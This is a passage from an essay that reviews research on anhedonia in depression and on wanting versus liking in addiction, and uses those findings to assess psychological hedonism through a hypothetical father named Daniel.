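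*Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology* (Pillny, Renz and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, January 2026) is a meta-analysis of 115 results from 68 studies of such tasks, with 3,697 participants. Willingness to work was lower than in healthy people by a Hedges' g of 0.28 in depression, 0.39 in bipolar disorder and 0.40 in schizophrenia and related disorders. Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. People who were only at risk of these conditions did not differ from healthy people.

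A difference of 0.28 is small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less willing to work than a randomly chosen healthy person about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Many depressed people therefore work as hard for rewards as healthy people do.

Pillny and colleagues also reviewed studies that fitted mathematical models to people's choices. They conclude that depressed people are more sensitive to effort, as in the second row of the table, whereas people with schizophrenia distribute their effort less systematically, partly because of cognitive difficulties. They compared these studies in words rather than pooling their numbers, so this conclusion is less secure than the overall difference.

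If they are right about depression, a low score on an effort task does not necessarily mean weak wanting. Daniel might feel drawn to going for a run but find it exhausting to put his shoes on. Fatigue is a symptom of depression, and someone who is tired or expects to fail has good reason to choose the easy task. Effort tasks show that some depressed people pursue rewards less, but they are a poor measure of incentive salience.

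### Learning from rewards

A person might also pursue rewards less because past rewards have had less influence on them. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to find out whether people with anhedonia value rewards less or learn from them more slowly. In their model, a person has an estimate Q of how much reward an action will bring, and updates it after each attempt:

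δₜ = ρrₜ − Qₜ

Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + αδₜ

The reward rₜ is 1 if the person receives it and 0 if not. Reward sensitivity, ρ, is how much the reward is worth to them. As in temporal-difference learning, δₜ is the prediction error and α is the learning rate.

Lower reward sensitivity makes the estimate settle at a lower level, while a lower learning rate makes it take longer to reach the same level. Early on, the two can look identical. Suppose one button always gives a reward, another never does, and a person starts with an estimate of zero for both. In the model, the chance of pressing the better button is 1/(1 + e^−Q), where Q is that button's estimated value. The table gives that chance after different numbers of rewards.

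| | After 5 rewards | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person (ρ = 2, α = 0.2) | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| Lower reward sensitivity (ρ = 1, α = 0.2) | 66% | 71% | 73% |
| Slower learning (ρ = 2, α = 0.08) | 66% | 76% | 86% |

After five rewards, nobody could tell the person who cares less about them from the person who learns slowly, but after thirty the slow learner has almost caught up.

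Huys and colleagues analysed data from 392 sessions of a longer and subtler task. A cartoon face appeared on a screen, and for a tenth of a second it had either a long mouth or one 1.5 millimetres shorter. People pressed a key to say which they had seen. Correct answers earned money 75 per cent of the time for one length and 30 per cent for the other. The mouths were hard to tell apart, and when people were unsure, those who had learned from their winnings tended to give the answer that was rewarded more often.

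People who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity, but anhedonia was unrelated to learning rate. When Huys and colleagues compared depressed and healthy people, a difference in reward sensitivity also explained the results much better than a difference in learning rate. But neither explanation was clearly better than assuming no difference between the groups, so the evidence linking reward sensitivity to anhedonia is stronger than the evidence linking it to a diagnosis of depression.

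Huys and colleagues are cautious about equating reward sensitivity with liking, although ρ is what a reward is worth to the person when it arrives. They measured only how past rewards affected later choices, which is closer to wanting. They suggest that the rewards may have had less impact at the time, and that this weaker liking then led to weaker wanting. That is possible, but their task did not measure enjoyment.

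Sahni and colleagues extended this approach to learning about effort. In one part of their task, participants chose between two shapes, one of which usually led to a picture of a puppy and the other to a less appealing picture of an adult dog. In another part, every choice led to a puppy, but one shape usually required 60 button presses and the other 35. People who reported less enjoyment at the time learned slightly less well which shape brought puppies and which saved effort, with correlations of about 0.17 and 0.18. Their choices were also more random. None of these results remained significant after Sahni and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, and learning rates were unrelated to depression or anhedonia. Only 16 of the 155 participants had a diagnosis of depression, so the results apply more to symptoms in young people generally than to patients.

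More random choices may reflect lower reward sensitivity rather than a separate problem. In a simple model like the one in the table, halving ρ has the same effect as doubling the randomness of a person's choices. So a student who picks the wrong shape may care little about puppies or may not be paying attention.

Other studies have found conflicting results on learning rates. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that among depressed people, those with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were more sensitive to rewards, the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found. Sahni and colleagues cite studies in which depressed people learned faster than others and studies in which they learned more slowly. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Pike and Robinson, which found no difference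 in learning rates when it combined published estimates. When Pike and Robinson used simulations to adjust for differences between the studies' tasks and models, patients with depression or anxiety learned slightly more slowly from rewards and faster from punishments.

Two papers from 2026 make the evidence on learning harder to interpret. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, people with more anhedonia did as well as others at finding the best of three options. In *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations*, people with more anhedonia initially expected the chances of reward to be more stable. Someone who expects stability has less reason to change their mind after a surprising result, so they may look like a slow learner.

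Studies may disagree partly because reward sensitivity and learning rate are hard to estimate separately. Higher reward sensitivity can make up for slower learning, so an error in estimating one tends to produce the opposite error in the other. In Huys and colleagues' data, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.41, at least partly for this reason. Studies with short tasks or few patients could easily attribute the same weak response to reward to different causes. The best-supported conclusion is that rewards often have less influence on the choices of people with anhedonia, but the reason is still uncertain.

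### Drugs that raise dopamine

If low dopamine causes the loss of wanting in anhedonia, drugs that raise dopamine should help. In *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, Ostinelli, Salanti and colleagues (2025) found 63 placebo-controlled trials of such drugs in people with depression, but only six reported effects on anhedonia. In those six trials, with 2,076 participants, the drugs reduced anhedonia by 0.24 standard deviations more than placebo did. The average effect could plausibly be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.46, and because the trials varied, a new trial might find no benefit.

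Five of the six trials tested bupropion, an antidepressant that also acts on the chemical messenger noradrenaline. In a separate analysis of 34 antidepressant trials, Ostinelli and colleagues compared drugs by their effects on answers to a single question about inability to feel. Bupropion's advantage over placebo was only 0.12, compared with 0.40 for duloxetine, which acts mainly on serotonin and noradrenaline, and 0.32 for paroxetine, which acts on serotonin. They conclude that acting on dopamine is neither necessary nor sufficient for treating anhedonia, although their results are consistent with dopamine playing some part.

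The trials are a poor test of whether dopamine restores wanting in particular, because none of them measured how people worked for rewards or learned from them. If dopamine affects wanting much more than liking, a question about inability to feel could miss most of the benefit. In stressed rats and mice, dopamine-raising drugs strongly increased the preference for sugar water over plain water, but the animals may have drunk more of it because they liked it more or because they wanted it more. Ostinelli and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left negative animal results unpublished.

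Huys and colleagues' data include an experiment with pramipexole, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. The low dose they analysed probably reduces bursts of dopamine, because it acts on receptors that neurons use to limit their own dopamine release. In healthy volunteers, it slowed learning but had little effect on reward sensitivity. People with more anhedonia showed the opposite pattern, which is another reason to doubt that anhedonia is simply a shortage of dopamine, although the experiment had only 24 participants.

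### Is anhedonia the mirror image of addiction?

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, wanting rises while liking stays level or falls. Anhedonia would be the exact mirror image if wanting fell while liking stayed the same. Schulz and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their patients, who wanted snacks less beforehand than healthy people did but liked them as much. Together with the other food studies, their results suggest that many patients lose wanting more clearly than liking. But these are group averages, and snacks are a minor pleasure, so we can't infer from them that Daniel still enjoys reading to his daughter.

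Other findings do not fit the mirror image. Some depressed people seem to be more put off by effort, which is different from being less drawn to a reward. Rewards also tend to have less influence on the choices of people with anhedonia, perhaps because they had less impact when they arrived. The pooled taste results also do not rule out a substantial loss of liking in some patients. Anhedonia therefore looks like a mixture of problems that patients have to different degrees. To find out how common each problem is, researchers would have to give the same large group of patients taste, effort and learning tests.

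One person can also have both conditions. Ostinelli and colleagues note that people with anhedonia may still crave particular foods or drugs. A depressed man might feel no pull toward his friends, meals or work but a strong pull toward whisky. This makes sense if addiction strengthens the pull of particular cues while depression weakens the pull of most other things. It would be impossible if addiction were simply too much wanting and anhedonia too little.

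In the patients who do fit the mirror image of addiction, wanting falls instead of rising, but liking changes less than wanting in both groups. A double dissociation between wanting and liking would also require people whose liking has gone but whose wanting is intact, like the singer who looks forward to choir practice every week but gets no pleasure from it.

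## Can people keep pursuing goals without pleasure?

Daniel has looked after his daughter every morning for months without enjoying it. Laboratory tests with snacks and button presses can't show whether depressed people hold on to goals like his, because the tests are short and the rewards are trivial. The psychologist Joanne Dickson and her colleagues have instead asked depressed people about their own goals.

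### The goals depressed people name

*Depressed people are not less motivated by personal goals* (Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman, 2011) compared 23 people in a major depressive episode with 26 who had never had a psychiatric disorder. Participants had 90 seconds to complete the sentence "In the future it will be important for me to…" in as many ways as they could, and another 90 seconds to list things they wanted to avoid. They then rated how important each goal was and how likely each outcome was. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* (Dickson, Moberly and colleagues, 2016) used the same task with 42 depressed people and 51 others.

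| Average | 2011: depressed | 2011: never depressed | 2016: depressed | 2016: never depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals to achieve | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Goals to avoid something | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Importance of goals to achieve | 5.9 out of 7 | 5.8 out of 7 | 7.7 out of 9 | 7.4 out of 9 |
| Likelihood of achieving them | 4.9 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 | 6.2 out of 9 | 7.3 out of 9 |
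| Likelihood that the unwanted things will happen | 4.0 out of 7 | 3.4 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 9 | 3.6 out of 9 |

In both studies, depressed people considered their goals as important as other people considered theirs, but were more pessimistic about them. The studies had different results for how many things depressed people wanted to achieve. The 2016 study found about two fewer than for other people, and this result is more reliable because the earlier study was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

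The equal importance ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants were asked for things that would be important, so they probably left out goals that had stopped mattering to them. The ratings show that depressed people still have goals they value, but not that they value everything they used to.

Depressed people's goals may also be vaguer. Dickson and Moberly (2013), in *Reduced Specificity of Personal Goals and Explanations for Goal Attainment*, counted a goal as specific if it had an explicit aim and mentioned a time, place or person. By this standard, "take my daughter swimming on Saturday" would count, but "be a better father" would not. Only 9.6 per cent of the things depressed people wanted to achieve were specific, compared with 28.4 per cent for people who had never been depressed. Depressed people also gave vaguer reasons why they might succeed. A vague goal is harder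 to act on because it doesn't specify the next step, so someone could value being a good father and still not know what to do.

This was probably not an independent sample, since the age ranges in both groups exactly match those in the 2011 study. *The relationship between depressive symptoms and positive emotional anticipation of goal achievement* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2023) found no link between depressive symptoms and vague goals among 263 students, although most probably had no diagnosis.

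The students with more symptoms considered their goals just as important as the other students did, but felt less motivated to pursue them and expected less pleasure from achieving them. These differences were small. A student who scored 40 points higher on the 80-point symptom scale would typically expect about half a point less pleasure on a seven-point scale. Still, the results suggest that people can become less motivated to pursue a goal they still think matters.

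### Painful engagement

Psychologists use the term painful engagement for the state of someone who expects to fail at a goal they value but can't give it up. For example, a woman might be sure that her brother will never speak to her again and still spend every evening drafting letters to him. Dickson and her colleagues suggested in 2011 that their depressed participants might be in this state, because the participants were pessimistic about goals they still considered important.

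One proposed cause is conditional goal setting, in which people believe they can be happy only if they reach a particular goal. The woman can't let go of the reconciliation if she thinks she will be miserable without it. *Goal Pursuit in Individuals with Chronic Pain* describes a similar pattern outside depression. People who thought they had to control their pain before they could achieve anything else were less willing to accept that it might have no solution, and less likely to believe that life could be meaningful despite it.

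*Personal Goals, Well-Being and Deliberate Self-Harm* (2016) gives some support to this explanation. In the study, 24 patients who had harmed themselves reported much lower well-being than 24 other hospital patients, but the two groups expected similar well-being if they achieved their goals. The patients who had harmed themselves therefore expected success to improve their lives more, which would be a reason to hold on to their goals even when success seemed unlikely. If that is why they held on, they were attached to these goals partly because they hoped to feel better.

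The 2016 study of depression tested painful engagement more directly, with a questionnaire on how easily people give up goals they can't reach. Dickson and her colleagues expected depressed people to find this harder, but the depressed participants reported finding it easier, averaging 11.1 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 8.9 for the others. They also reported finding it harder to take up new goals.

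This counts against the idea that depressed people generally can't let go of goals. But their score of 11.1 is slightly below the middle of the scale, so they did not describe giving up as easy. They may also give up on goals that only seem impossible, or stop trying to reach a goal while still caring about it. The questionnaire covers both effort and attachment, but Dickson and colleagues could not separate the two in people's answers.

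*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) covers 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. According to leading theories described in the review, people suffer if they stop working toward a goal but remain attached to it, or if they keep working toward one they no longer care about. The review also cites evidence that people find it harder to abandon goals that fit their interests and sense of who they are than goals they pursue under pressure. Daniel might therefore find it easy to give up a promotion his boss wants for him but very hard to give up being a good father.

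### Acting before enjoying

Many depressed people put off activities until they feel like doing them. In behavioural activation, a therapy for depression, patients schedule activities and try to do them whatever their mood. Daniel might keep a diary for a week and notice that he feels worst on the afternoons he spends in bed going over his failures. He and his therapist would look at what leads up to those afternoons and what follows them. They might plan coffee with a friend at two o'clock on Tuesday, and Daniel would go even if he didn't want to.

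Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016) tested this therapy in the COBRA trial, reported in *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*. They randomly assigned 440 adults in England with major depression to behavioural activation or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which focuses on testing and changing negative beliefs. Patients in both groups could have up to 20 hour-long sessions over 16 weeks. Accredited therapists delivered CBT, while junior mental health workers delivered behavioural activation after five days of training.

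The main measure was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27. The researchers decided in advance to accept behavioural activation as no worse than CBT if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 1.9 points. That margin was half the therapy's average advantage over control conditions in earlier trials.

A year later, both groups averaged 8.4, down from between 17 and 18. The true difference could plausibly have been up to about 1.5 points in either direction, so behavioural activation passed the test. About two-thirds of the people in each group who completed the questionnaire had recovered (scored 9 or less). COBRA had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have recovered anyway, and nearly four in five patients were taking antidepressants.

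Pleasure improved less than depression did. Alsayednasser, Widnall and colleagues (2022), in *How well do Cognitive Behavioural Therapy and Behavioural Activation for depression repair anhedonia?*, analysed the COBRA patients' answers to the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale. The average score fell from 32 to about 26 in the first six months, roughly halfway to the healthy average of 20, and then stopped improving. The two therapies did equally well, even though behavioural activation focuses more on rewarding activities.

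| Share of patients in the clinical range | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | 91% | 58% | 49% | 56% |
| Depression | 94% | 45% | 34% | 37% |

The size of the gap depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose for each questionnaire. But other trials also suggest that treatment has a limited effect on anhedonia. HMP Global Learning Network's *Evidence-Based Treatments Modestly Improve Anhedonia in Depression* describes Daniel Pugh and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 22 trials with 3,287 adults. Recommended drugs and psychotherapies reduced anhedonia by 0.26 standard deviations more than a placebo, a waiting list or usual care did. Dopamine-raising drugs had about the same effect.

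Patients in the COBRA trial started behavioural activation when most of them were reporting little pleasure, and two-thirds attended at least eight sessions. People can therefore begin to act before their enjoyment returns. But these patients may have acted in the hope of feeling better, since that is why people go to therapy.

The patients might not have been able to continue indefinitely without enjoyment. Behavioural activation aims to reconnect people with things they find rewarding, so it relies on at least some of the activities becoming worthwhile to them. Daniel might feel nothing at the first three coffees and a little warmth at the fourth, and that warmth might be why he goes to a tenth. The trial did not record how much patients enjoyed each activity, so it can't show whether they kept up the ones they never enjoyed.

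One result from Alsayednasser and colleagues suggests that enjoyment does matter. Among patients who had behavioural activation, each extra point of anhedonia at the start predicted about seven fewer days free of depression over the next 18 months. The researchers found no such relationship in the CBT group. Perhaps behavioural activation, which is built around planned activities, helped patients less if they got little from those activities. But the researchers ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran, so this result needs repeating.

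### Listlessness

Daniel has lost the pleasure but still acts. Philosophers have also described people who lose motivation but still judge that they should act. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that illness, tiredness or despair can weaken a person's desire to do good without changing their view of what is good.

Alfred Mele developed this idea in *Internalist Moral Cognitivism and Listlessness* (1996). He imagined a woman who has helped her sick uncle for years because she believes she ought to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes severely depressed. She still believes she ought to help her uncle but has no motivation at all to do so.

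If such a person is possible, a strong form of motivational internalism is false. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it.

Internalists can reply that the woman no longer really makes the judgement. When she says she ought to help, she may only be repeating what she used to think, as someone who has lost their faith might still call it a sin to miss Mass. Or she may still have some motivation, but too little to overcome her grief and exhaustion. If her uncle started choking in front of her, she might get up at once.

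Michael Smith defends a weaker internalism that allows for cases like Mele's. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people who judge that they ought to do something will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational, and that depression can cause such irrationality. The difficulty is defining practical irrationality without simply calling it a failure to be moved by one's judgements.

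The woman might show that she still holds her judgement by feeling guilty about her uncle or asking her sister to visit him. But excessive guilt is a symptom of depression, and people can feel guilty about things they don't believe were wrong. Asking her sister would be better evidence, but it would also show that she had some motivation to see her uncle cared for. A complete loss of motivation with the judgement intact is therefore conceivable but very hard to confirm.

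A partial loss is more plausible. Students in Anderson and colleagues' study who had more symptoms of depression felt less motivated to pursue their goals, even though they considered them just as important. But they also thought success less likely, which is an ordinary reason to try less hard. If depression can weaken the link between judging a goal important and acting on it, Daniel's belief that his daughter needs him may not fully explain why he gets up at six.

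### Other reasons to carry on

Daniel might be acting for any of several reasons. They predict different things about when he would stop.

| What keeps him going | How it might work | When he would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | He thinks a father owes this to his child | If he no longer thought he owed it |
| Fear | He dreads what will happen to her, or how guilty he will feel | If he were sure that nothing bad would follow |
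| Expected relief | Reading to her interrupts his worst thoughts | If something easier worked as well |
| Habit | The alarm goes off and he is in the kitchen before he has thought about it | If his routine changed |
| Remembered pleasure | He used to love these mornings and expects to again | If he became convinced that the pleasure would never return |
| Small pleasures | She mispronounces a word and he is briefly amused | If these moments disappeared |

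Duty is the explanation that depends least on pleasure. But people who neglect a duty often feel guilty, so it is hard to tell, perhaps even for Daniel, whether he acts because of what he owes his daughter or to avoid guilt.

Fear could also be why he doesn't enjoy the mornings. *What's the Goal?* proposes that people get less pleasure from an activity when they do it to avoid a loss. Someone who goes to a party only to avoid offending the host will probably spend the evening watching for signs of offence. Daniel may likewise be too busy checking that he isn't failing his daughter to enjoy her company. Anderson and colleagues suggest that imagining how bad failure would feel might motivate people to pursue a goal, but they asked their students only about positive emotions.

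There is some evidence that activities can bring relief. Sahni (2025), in *Anhedonia and Depression in Youth*, used phone prompts to ask 71 people aged 16 to 25 about their activities and moods seven times a day for six days. Leisure activities and company reduced negative feelings more in people with more depressive symptoms, but did not give them a larger increase in positive feelings. A person could therefore have a good reason to see friends even if they did not enjoy it.

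Habit may explain some of what Daniel does at six in the morning, when he is hardly awake. But nobody has ever offered to take over his daughter's care permanently, so habit doesn't explain why he would refuse such an offer.

Remembered pleasure can motivate someone by leading them to expect more of it. In a related analysis of 80 young people, Sahni found that the more those with severe symptoms had looked forward to planned leisure and social activities, the more likely they were to take part and the more they enjoyed them. This suggests that expected pleasure still guides what many depressed people do, even if they expect less of it than others.

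Questionnaires can miss small pleasures, as Schulz and colleagues' study of snacks suggested. Prompting people seven times a day is better, but a prompt will rarely arrive in the few seconds after a child says something funny. If Daniel believes he enjoys nothing, he may not remember that moment by the evening.

### Ruling out the alternatives

A better study would follow depressed people for several months as they pursued goals they had chosen themselves. Before each activity, participants would report how much pleasure and relief they expected, how bad they would feel if they didn't do it, and whether they still endorsed the goal. During the activity and just afterwards, they would rate their pleasure and negative feelings separately. Short video recordings could help detect enjoyment that participants had not noticed, though a blank face would not rule it out. The study would also need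 a record of what people actually did, because someone who feels like a failure may underestimate how much they have done.

These measurements would show which explanations were possible, but the researchers would have to change the participants' circumstances to find out which was right. They could move an activity to a new time and place to disrupt a habit, or offer an easier source of relief. To test for guilt, they could have someone the participant trusts take over a task for a day, with everyone's approval, and see whether the participant still chose to do it. Any participants who persisted through all these changes, while expecting little pleasure and feeling none, would be the best evidence that goal pursuit can continue after pleasure is gone.

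The studies of depression described here show that depressed people still value some goals, and that patients can start activities while reporting little enjoyment. None of them comes close to showing whether anyone keeps pursuing goals for months with no pleasure, no relief and no expectation of either.

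## Do these conditions refute psychological hedonism?

Daniel may get up at six only because he would feel guilty if he didn't. Marta may buy cocaine for the little pleasure it still gives her, or to make the craving stop. As long as these explanations are possible, a hedonist can say that both are seeking pleasure or less pain. Whether that is enough to defend hedonism depends on which of at least three claims the hedonist is making.

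### Three claims

Psychological hedonism is a claim about aims. It holds that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonistic explanations like this were especially prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

The claim about learning is that people acquire their desires through past pleasure. A child who enjoys splashing in a pool comes to want to swim, and may later want to swim for its own sake.

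The claim about prospects is that people act on whichever prospect is most pleasant to think of now. Someone might love planning revenge while knowing that carrying it out will be miserable. John Stuart Mill similarly thought it impossible to desire anything except "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant" (quoted in Heathwood, 2007, *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*).

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, rejects the claim about aims but defends a strong claim related to the one about learning. On his view, people can ultimately desire many things, but each desire lasts only because the person associates it with pleasure. That pleasure can come from getting the thing or merely from imagining it, so a monk who never has sex can still want it all his life.

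The three claims make different predictions:

| Claim | Addiction | Anhedonia |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Someone who expects neither pleasure nor relief from a drug will not seek it | Someone who expects no pleasure from a goal, and no pain from dropping it, will drop it |
| Learning | Nobody comes to want a drug that has never brought them pleasure or relief | Goals can outlast the pleasure that created them, though on Garson's version they soon disappear if even imagining success brings no pleasure |
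| Prospects | Just before using, the person finds the thought of the drug more pleasant than the thought of going without | People pursue only goals that they like thinking about, or that they would hate to think of neglecting |

### Berridge's argument

Berridge's research supports an argument against the claim about aims:

1. Incentive salience can make someone want a thing that they neither remember nor expect to be pleasant.
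2. Someone who wants a thing in this way does not want it as a means to pleasure.
3. This kind of wanting can move the person to act.
4. Therefore, not all motivation aims at pleasure.

Berridge (2023) supports the first premise, which is the boldest, by arguing that incentive salience can even create desires for outcomes that the individual remembers as bad and predicts will be bad. The salt experiment is the best-known example. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a change in κ can likewise make a cue more motivating without changing how much the animal expects to like the reward.

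A hedonist can respond that drugs distort expectations. If dopamine signals that an outcome was better than expected, a drug that releases dopamine could leave an exaggerated "memory" of pleasure. Marta would then want cocaine because, at some level, she wrongly expected it to feel wonderful, so her ultimate desire would still be for pleasure.

Holton and Berridge answer with Cindy Wyvell's version of the amphetamine experiments, in which a sound served as the cue for sugar. Rats given amphetamine pressed a lever over 50 per cent more than untreated rats while the sound was on, but no more than untreated rats when it was off. If amphetamine had made the rats expect more pleasure from sugar, they should have pressed more in silence too. A hedonist could suppose that their expectations jumped each time the sound came on, but the only evidence for this would be the pressing itself.

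The evidence from people is weaker. Garson consulted Berridge and reported that there seemed to be no well-documented case of a person who strongly desired something while believing it would bring them no pleasure. The Parkinson's patients who take too much L-dopa come closest, since some don't greatly enjoy the drug and may realise this. Garson thinks only a complete separation of wanting from expected pleasure in a human would decisively refute the claim about aims.

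That may be asking too much. Hedonists also have to explain how strongly people want things. If Marta expects cocaine to be slightly pleasant and dinner with her sister to be very pleasant, and pleasure is all she ultimately wants, she should want the dinner more. Impatience could explain why she chooses the cocaine, but not if the dinner is ready and the dealer is an hour away.

### Schroeder's objection

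The philosopher Timothy Schroeder agrees that hedonism is false but thinks Berridge's arguments fail to refute it on their own. In the abstract of his conference talk *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together* (2014), he states that the neuroscience refutes hedonism only in combination with some philosophical principles. He doesn't identify the principles or Berridge's mistake there, but the theory of desire he developed with Nomy Arpaly suggests what they might be.

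The likely weak point is the step from being moved to having a desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) illustrates the difference with the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he desires the radios to be on. If incentive salience moves Marta in the same way, it explains what she does without being one of her desires, and all her desires could still be for pleasure.

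Arpaly and Schroeder argue that addictive behaviour does not come from an ultimate desire for the drug, that is, a desire to have it for its own sake. In their view, desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward-learning system treating it as a reward when it arrives. This system compares the reward it predicted with the reward that arrives, where "reward" means whatever triggers this kind of learning, whether or not it feels good. In addiction, the system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers, so the fault is in the prediction and not in the person's desires. If they are right, Berridge's cases show people acting without an ultimate desire, not people who ultimately desire something other than pleasure.

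The same theory suggests a way to refute hedonism by combining philosophy and neuroscience. The argument would start from the philosophical principle that desires are whatever brain states normally cause intentional action, and add the neuroscientific finding that the reward-learning system normally causes such action. What a person desires would then depend on what that system treats as rewards. Arpaly and Schroeder describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he gets a step right. If the smile triggers a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, he desires the smile, or more likely the approval behind it. His brain doesn't have to represent his own pleasure for this to happen, so he ultimately desires something other than pleasure.

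Schroeder's account of pleasure leads to the same conclusion. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes pleasure to be a way of sensing that more of what one desires is coming about. If so, people must desire other things before they can feel pleasure. The reviewer finds this account arbitrary.

The combined argument depends on its theory of desire, which Pober disputes. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Homer buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer desired a certain taste, not the bar itself, and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar, so he identifies desires with the rewards the system predicts instead of those it receives. On this revised theory, Marta's inflated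 prediction is itself a desire for cocaine, which supplies the step missing from Berridge's argument. Berridge would probably reject this step, because he argues that desire is distinct from prediction.

### Hedonist replies

A hedonist who does not accept Arpaly and Schroeder's theory can still deny that incentive salience is an ultimate desire. Marta's hour of searching for a dealer makes that denial hard to maintain. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy draft, points out that people with addiction plan elaborately, become anxious and frustrated when they fail, and will take the drug in an unfamiliar way if no other way is available. It concludes that the pull gives them a goal, which they then pursue as they would any other. Radioman, by contrast, has only a disposition to flip switches. The hedonist could reserve the term "ultimate desire" for considered desires, but would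 then be admitting that people pursue some goals without aiming at pleasure.

Relief is a more promising explanation. One man told Kennett and colleagues that injecting brought the kind of relief people get when they stop hitting their head on a wall. But relief doesn't explain why the L-dopa patients want more just after a dose, when they should feel the least need for relief. A second objection draws on Joseph Butler, who argued in a 1726 sermon that getting what we want pleases us because we already wanted it. Similarly, if craving is unpleasant because the person wants a drug and doesn't have it, the wish for relief depends on the wanting and can't be its source. A hedonist could answer that craving is more like an itch, which is unpleasant before anyone thinks of scratching. So the timing of the L-dopa patients' wanting is better evidence against the relief explanation than Butler's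 point is.

The equivalent reply for Daniel is that he wants less pain. Suppose someone offers to take over his daughter's care permanently and to give him a pill that would make him forget he ever had her. He would feel no guilt or loss. If he ultimately wants only less pain, he should accept, but most people would expect him to refuse. Their expectation is some evidence against the reply, but it reflects what people believe about fathers, so it is weaker evidence than a father's actual choice would be.

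Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson give an evolutionary reason to think parents care about their children directly. Parents who looked after their children only for pleasure would stop if they no longer expected any, so natural selection would probably favour direct care as more reliable. Stephen Stich replied that hedonistic parents would be just as reliable if nothing could shake their belief that caring for their children brings them pleasure. Depression is a natural test of this suggestion, because a father who says he expects no pleasure from his daughter but looks after her anyway does not seem to be relying on such a belief. The hedonist then has to return to the explanation that the father acts to avoid guilt, which existing studies of depression have not ruled out.

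People might also pursue pleasures they cannot feel. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to the brain when sugar and fat arrive. Unfelt liking might explain why Fischman's cocaine users kept pressing a button they called worthless, though it would be strange to say that they were aiming at a pleasure they could not detect. Unfelt liking does not explain the behavior of Wyvell's rats, because amphetamine did not increase their facial reactions, which can reveal liking whether or not an animal feels it.

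Carolyn Morillo used brain research to defend hedonism in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). She identified pleasure with the event in the brain's reward system that made animals like Olds's rats keep pressing a lever. In her view, only this event motivates people in its own right, and everything else motivates them through its connection with the event. Carruthers lists her among the philosophers who think of pleasure as a felt part of experience that is attractive in itself.

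Experiments on rats now count against Morillo's view, reasonable in 1990, that one event could be both the pleasure and the motivation. If that event is a release of dopamine, it motivates but is not pleasure, because rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still liked sugar. If it is activity in the hedonic hotspots, it may well be pleasure, but it isn't what made Wyvell's rats press harder. Even *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which treats wanting and liking as normally two sides of the same reward, describes the reward itself as the goal and the emotion as following when the animal gets it.

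Addiction and anhedonia therefore do not refute the claim about aims, because in every human case so far the person might still have expected some pleasure or relief. But they make the claim much less plausible. To keep it, a hedonist needs a separate explanation for each of the L-dopa patients, the cocaine users and Daniel, and each explanation has little independent support.

### Is pleasure itself a kind of desire?

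Berridge's argument assumes that pleasure and desire are different. Heathwood disagrees, at least about sensory pleasure. Like Crisp, he defines pleasures by the person's desire for them rather than by a feeling that all pleasures share. On his theory, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person desires at that time, for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring.

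Each part of the definition handles a problem case. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so the sting is not a pleasure. Someone else longs for Froot Loops, the sugary cereal they loved as a child, and gets exactly the taste they remember, but now finds it sickly. They wanted a taste of that kind, but do not want this one now that they have it.

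Extra dopamine makes rats want sugar more without liking it more, and rats with almost no dopamine still like sugar even though they pursue nothing. These findings seem to contradict the theory that liking a sensation consists in desiring it. If that theory were true, more desire should mean more pleasure, and an animal without desire should feel none.

Part of the conflict disappears because these desires are for something in the future. When Marta passes the bar, she wants cocaine she does not yet have. Her desire can't make a sensation pleasant before it exists, and she may not want the sensation for its own sake when it comes. Similarly, the L-dopa patients want another dose, which is different from wanting the feeling they have now.

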